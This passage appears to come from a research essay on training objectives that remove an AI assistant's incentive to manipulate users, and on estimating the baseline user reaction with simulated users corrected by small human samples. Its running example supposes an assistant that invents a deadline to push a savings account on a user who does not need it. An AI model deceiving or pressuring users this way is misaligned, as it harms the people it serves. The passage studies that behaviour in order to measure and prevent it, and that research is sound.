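Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the natural distribution. The designer can assume that the delicate state stays as it was, apply a rule for how it usually develops, or work out how it would develop if a trustworthy policy controlled the agent. They consider the last the most principled, but it requires a good simulation of everything the agent affects, which for an assistant includes the user.

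An experiment with real people can't fully replace the simulation once a conversation has more than one step. The assistant's first message changes the transcript, which affects both the rest of the reward and what the user wants next. The objective uses the actual transcript for the reward but an honest one for the user's wishes. No real person can read both versions as their only conversation, but a simulation can give each version to a separate copy of the user.

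Even an inaccurate estimate removes the incentive to manipulate, as long as it doesn't depend on what the assistant does. If a simulator wrongly put the woman's baseline chance of wanting the account at 60%, honest terms and the invented deadline would both score 6, so the deadline would still bring no advantage.

The error would also do harm by leading the assistant to recommend the account to someone who probably doesn't want it. Suppose the assistant could instead help her compare other accounts, which earns 5 points whatever she wants. Promoting the account scores 3 with the correct baseline, so the assistant would make the comparison. With the wrong baseline, promoting it scores 6, so the assistant would recommend it.

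If the persona were based on the manipulative conversation, the assistant would again have an incentive to manipulate the user, because doing so could raise the simulated baseline and therefore the assistant's score.

### Choosing the reference assistant

The definition works with any default action, so it doesn't specify which assistant should serve as the reference. Farquhar and colleagues recommend a trustworthy policy without saying what makes one trustworthy. In their recommender experiment, they used random recommendations, as Carroll and colleagues did, but these have no sensible equivalent in conversation.

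Several assistants could plausibly serve as the reference for the savings account. One might never mention the account, another might read out its terms, and a third might also ask about her plans and point out that she will need the money next year. Suppose she would have a 10%, 30% and 20% chance, respectively, of wanting the account after talking to them. The manipulative assistant's 80% would then be an increase of 70, 50 or 60 percentage points, depending on the reference, even if every estimate were perfect.

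The paper's one restriction is that the natural distribution must not depend on the agent's current policy. If it did, the usual guarantees that training will converge would no longer apply. This rules out using the latest version of the assistant being trained as the reference. An earlier, fixed version would satisfy the restriction, but if that version was already manipulative, the baseline would include its manipulation.

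Designers also have to decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. If they protect all of the user's beliefs, an assistant has no incentive to correct her mistake about the interest rate, but if they protect only her preferences, it could still have an incentive to give her false beliefs.

### How bias enters the estimate

A simulator's bias for a message x is the average simulated reaction minus the average human reaction:

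b(x) = s(x) − h(x)

*This human study did not involve human subjects* takes a similar definition from work by Ludwig and colleagues. If x₀ is the reference assistant's message and x₁ is the manipulative one, the true effect of manipulation is h(x₁) − h(x₀). There are two obvious ways to estimate it with a simulator:

- Simulate both messages. The result is s(x₁) − s(x₀), which is wrong by b(x₁) − b(x₀).
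- Measure real people after the manipulative message and subtract a simulated baseline. The result is h(x₁) − s(x₀), which is wrong by −b(x₀).

The simulated baseline itself is wrong by b(x₀). In the simulated contrast, the bias cancels only if it is the same for both messages.

In an invented example, the reaction is how far users move towards the option that the manipulative assistant promotes.

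| | Neutral reply | Manipulative reply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Simulated users | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Bias | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 |

The simulated contrast has the right sign but is half the true size. Subtracting the simulated baseline from the measured human reaction gives 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10, so the manipulative assistant appears to have moved people away from the option it promoted. This estimate is further from the truth than the fully simulated contrast, although it looks more trustworthy because it uses real human data.

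If simulated users instead moved exactly twice as far as people, by 0.20 and 0.60, the simulated contrast would be 0.40, twice the true effect. Subtracting the simulated baseline from people's movement after the manipulative message would give 0.10, which is closer to the true effect of 0.20. Measuring people after the manipulative message helps only if the simulator's baseline bias is smaller than the difference between its biases in the two conditions, and a designer can't know this without human data from both.

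Running more simulations makes the average simulated reaction more precise but no closer to the human one. Even highly accurate individual answers can produce a biased estimate. *This human study did not involve human subjects* describes a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, yet an analysis that used them in place of human labels was biased by roughly 30%. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Such a bias can arise when the errors go in opposite directions in the two conditions.

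There is little reason to expect equal biases in practice. In the experiment by Pohl and colleagues, the models' errors differed between sets of comments, even though the people, topics and instructions were the same. A neutral reply and a manipulative one probably differ more than two sets of Reddit comments do.

### Which way the known biases push

Earlier comparisons with people give some indication of the sign of b(x₀) and of the error in the contrast.

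| Known bias | Effect on the simulated baseline | Effect on the simulated contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong starting stance | Final stance often too neutral; effect on movement unknown | None if movement doesn't depend on the starting stance; otherwise unknown |
| Excess readiness to move | Too much movement towards whatever the reply supports | Often too large, but direction not certain |
| Compressed variance | Average not necessarily affected; shares of users can be too high or too low | Average not necessarily affected; standardised effect too large |
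| Cooperativeness | Probably too close to what the reference assistant recommends | Unknown |

Simulated users who start too close to neutral will probably also finish too close to it, so their final stance will be too low in a population that favours the option and too high in one that opposes it. This error cancels out in a comparison between a manipulative and a non-manipulative message if each message would move users equally far from any starting point. Often it can't, because someone already at the top of a scale has no room to move up. A simulator that places such people in the middle can exaggerate how far a manipulative message would move them.

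Simulated users change their stance more readily than real people do. When a reply supports no side, the extra changes can go in both directions and cancel out, but when it gives advice, they will mostly follow the advice. If an honest assistant also recommends the savings account, the simulated baseline will therefore be too high, and subtracting it from the human reaction will make the manipulative assistant look less harmful than it is.

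Whether the simulated contrast is too large or too small depends on which message simulated users overreact to more. In most archives of experiments, simulators appear to exaggerate contrasts, but those experiments mostly compared ordinary messages. People may barely react to a neutral reply that simulated users readily react to, as in the invented example, and the contrast would then be too small.

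If simulated users vary less than real people, the simulation can get the average reaction right but still give the wrong share of users who pass a threshold. Suppose users' desire for the account follows a bell curve with an average of 5 on a ten-point scale, and they open it if they score above 7. If the standard deviation among real users is 2, about 16% would open it without manipulation. If it is 1 in the simulation, only about 2% would. If 40% of people opened the account after talking to the manipulative assistant, we would attribute 38 percentage points to manipulation using the simulated baseline, instead of 24.

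The error reverses if most people would have opened the account anyway. With a threshold of 4, the real baseline is 69% and the simulated one is 84%, so using the simulated baseline would understate the manipulation's effect. The average can also shift when the simulator compresses the variation in answers by giving the most common one every time.

**Cooperativeness.** It is unclear how far simulated users' praise and promises to follow advice carry over to what they would do, but their cooperativeness probably moves the baseline toward the reference assistant's recommendation. The direction of the error can therefore depend on which reference assistant the designer chooses. If the honest assistant warns against the account, too few simulated users will want it, and the estimate will exaggerate the harm done by manipulation. If it recommends the account, too many will want it, and the estimate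 will understate the harm.

These biases can also partly cancel, so calculating their combined effect requires knowing how large each one is for both messages. The experiment with good and bad shopping assistants comes closest to providing such figures, but its bad assistant was mainly confusing rather than manipulative. In a long conversation, simulation drift could also change the biases from turn to turn.

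### Correcting a simulation with a small human sample

Researchers can measure the bias directly if they can recruit some people for the baseline condition. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to combine a small set of real measurements with a large set of predictions. The method gives valid confidence intervals however inaccurate the predictions are. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applied the method to language models that simulate participants in experiments.

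To estimate an average baseline reaction, the method would work as follows:

1. A sample of n people talk to the reference assistant, and researchers record each person's reaction, Yᵢ.
2. The simulator predicts the reaction of each of these people, f(Xᵢ), from information collected before the conversation.
3. It also predicts the reactions of N other people from the same population, f(X̃ⱼ).
4. The researchers combine the three averages:

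θ̂ = (1/n) Σ Yᵢ + λ [(1/N) Σ f(X̃ⱼ) − (1/n) Σ f(Xᵢ)]

The estimate starts from the human average, and the bracket corrects for chance in who joined the human sample. If the simulator predicts stronger reactions from people in the sample than from the population, the sample probably contains too many people who react strongly, and the formula lowers the estimate. The simulator's average bias shifts both terms in the bracket equally, so it cancels. The weight λ scales the correction.

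Suppose the true average is 0.10, as in the example above, but the 100 people in the sample happen to average 0.12. The simulator predicts 0.43 for them and 0.40 for a large number of others. With λ = 0.31, the estimate is

0.12 + 0.31 × (0.40 − 0.43) ≈ 0.111

The simulator's predictions are far too high, yet they bring the estimate closer to the truth.

The original method used a weight of λ = 1, which can make the estimate less precise than one based on the human data alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) solved this by choosing the weight from the data, so a useless simulator gets a weight near zero.

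### How many people a simulator is worth

The gain depends on r, the correlation between real and simulated reactions across people. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, derive formulas from which the gain follows directly. If σ_Y and σ_f are the standard deviations of the real and simulated reactions, and the number of simulations is unlimited, the variance of the estimate is

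(σ_Y² + λ²σ_f² − 2λrσ_Yσ_f) / n

This is smallest when λ = rσ_Y/σ_f, which gives

σ_Y²(1 − r²) / n

The average of m people without any simulations has a variance of σ_Y²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of people who would provide the same precision on their own:

m = n / (1 − r²)

For illustration, a correlation of 0.31 gives r² ≈ 0.096, so 100 people are worth 100/0.904, or about 111.

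| Correlation between real and simulated reactions | What 100 people are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 104 |
| 0.31 | 111 |
| 0.50 | 133 |
| 0.70 | 196 |
| 0.90 | 526 |

These figures assume the best weight. If the real and simulated reactions had equal spread and a correlation of 0.31, a weight of 1 would make 100 people worth only about 72. A larger weight can correct for variance compression. If the simulated spread were a quarter of the human one at the same correlation, the best weight would be 1.24, and 100 people would still be worth 111.

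Adding simulations beyond a moderate number helps little. With 1,000 simulated people and a correlation of 0.31, 100 real people already provide about as much information as 110 would without the simulator. The simulator's value therefore depends almost entirely on how well it distinguishes people who react strongly from those who don't, which is where simulators have been weakest. Even when models could read people's own replies, their predictions of belief change had correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.5 with the actual changes.

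Actual gains have been about this size. *This human study did not involve human subjects* reports that Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones, which made the human sample as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions. By the formulas above, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. In two large social surveys, Krsteski and colleagues used 100 human responses and increased the effective sample size by up to 14%.

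Better models could raise these figures, but only up to a limit, because people are inconsistent. In the survey where 61.2% of the variation between people was stable, even a perfect simulator could make a sample of 100 people only as informative as a sample of about 258.

Even when simulations are cheap, most of the budget still needs to go to people. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) derives estimators for randomised experiments that combine human responses with predictions. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026), the software guide, gives an example with invented data in which a human response costs $5 and a prediction costs one cent. With a budget of $5,000, the recommended design uses 970 people and spends only about $150 on predictions. This reduces the expected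 standard error from 0.060 to 0.043, a large gain, but the invented predictions correlate with the outcomes at roughly 0.6 to 0.8.

Once real people have been asked, the simulator may add too little to be worth using. If people's reactions have a standard deviation of 0.4, the average of 100 people has a standard error of 0.040. Adding a simulator whose predictions have a correlation of 0.31 with those reactions reduces this to 0.038. Most of the improvement over the uncorrected simulation, which was wrong by 0.30, comes from asking people.

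### What the human sample must have seen

The correction works only if the people in the sample saw the baseline condition. A company may already have plenty of data from users of its manipulative assistant, but it can use those data only to estimate b(x₁), not b(x₀). In the invented example, subtracting b(x₁) from the simulated baseline gives 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20, but the true baseline is 0.10.

Comparing people's reaction with this wrongly corrected baseline gives

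h(x₁) − [s(x₀) − b(x₁)] = s(x₁) − s(x₀)

which is just the simulated contrast. The human data have cancelled out, and the result is 0.10, exactly as if nobody had collected them. The calculation would still look like a correction based on real users.

To estimate the effect of manipulation, researchers would ideally assign people at random to an honest reference assistant or a manipulative one, then correct the simulated average for each assistant using data from the people assigned to it. Otherwise, users who chose the manipulative assistant may differ from those recruited to test the reference assistant. Both groups should also come from the population that the simulations are meant to represent. If the participants are mostly young and confident with technology, the correction may be wrong for older users.

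A simulator must be corrected with data from people it has not learned from. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that using the same data for both purposes makes the predictions look more accurate than they are and the confidence intervals too narrow. A designer who adjusts a prompt until the simulator matches 100 participants needs different participants for the correction, or can split the sample and use each part for only one purpose at a time.

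Changing the reference assistant also changes x₀, so the old human sample no longer measures the relevant bias. Simulators have had some success with unseen assistants, but relying on this would again mean assuming that the bias stays the same. A designer comparing three possible references would need people to talk to all three.

### From the average to one user

Prediction-powered inference corrects an average, but a path-specific objective may need the baseline reaction of the individual user whose conversation it scores. *This human study did not involve human subjects* describes another method that partly meets this need. Ludwig and colleagues use the human sample to learn how the bias varies with the characteristics of each case, then subtract the predicted bias from each simulated response. This could reveal, for example, that a simulator overestimates how readily older users accept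 advice. With only 100 people, though, the differences it finds could easily be due to chance.

Even a perfect correction for each group's bias would not account for differences between individuals within the group. With a correlation of 0.31, the best linear adjustment of the simulator's predictions reduces the typical error for one person by only about 5%, compared with predicting the average reaction for everyone. For the woman with the savings account, the designer would know the average reaction to an honest assistant fairly well, but would still know little about how far her own reaction would have differed from that average.
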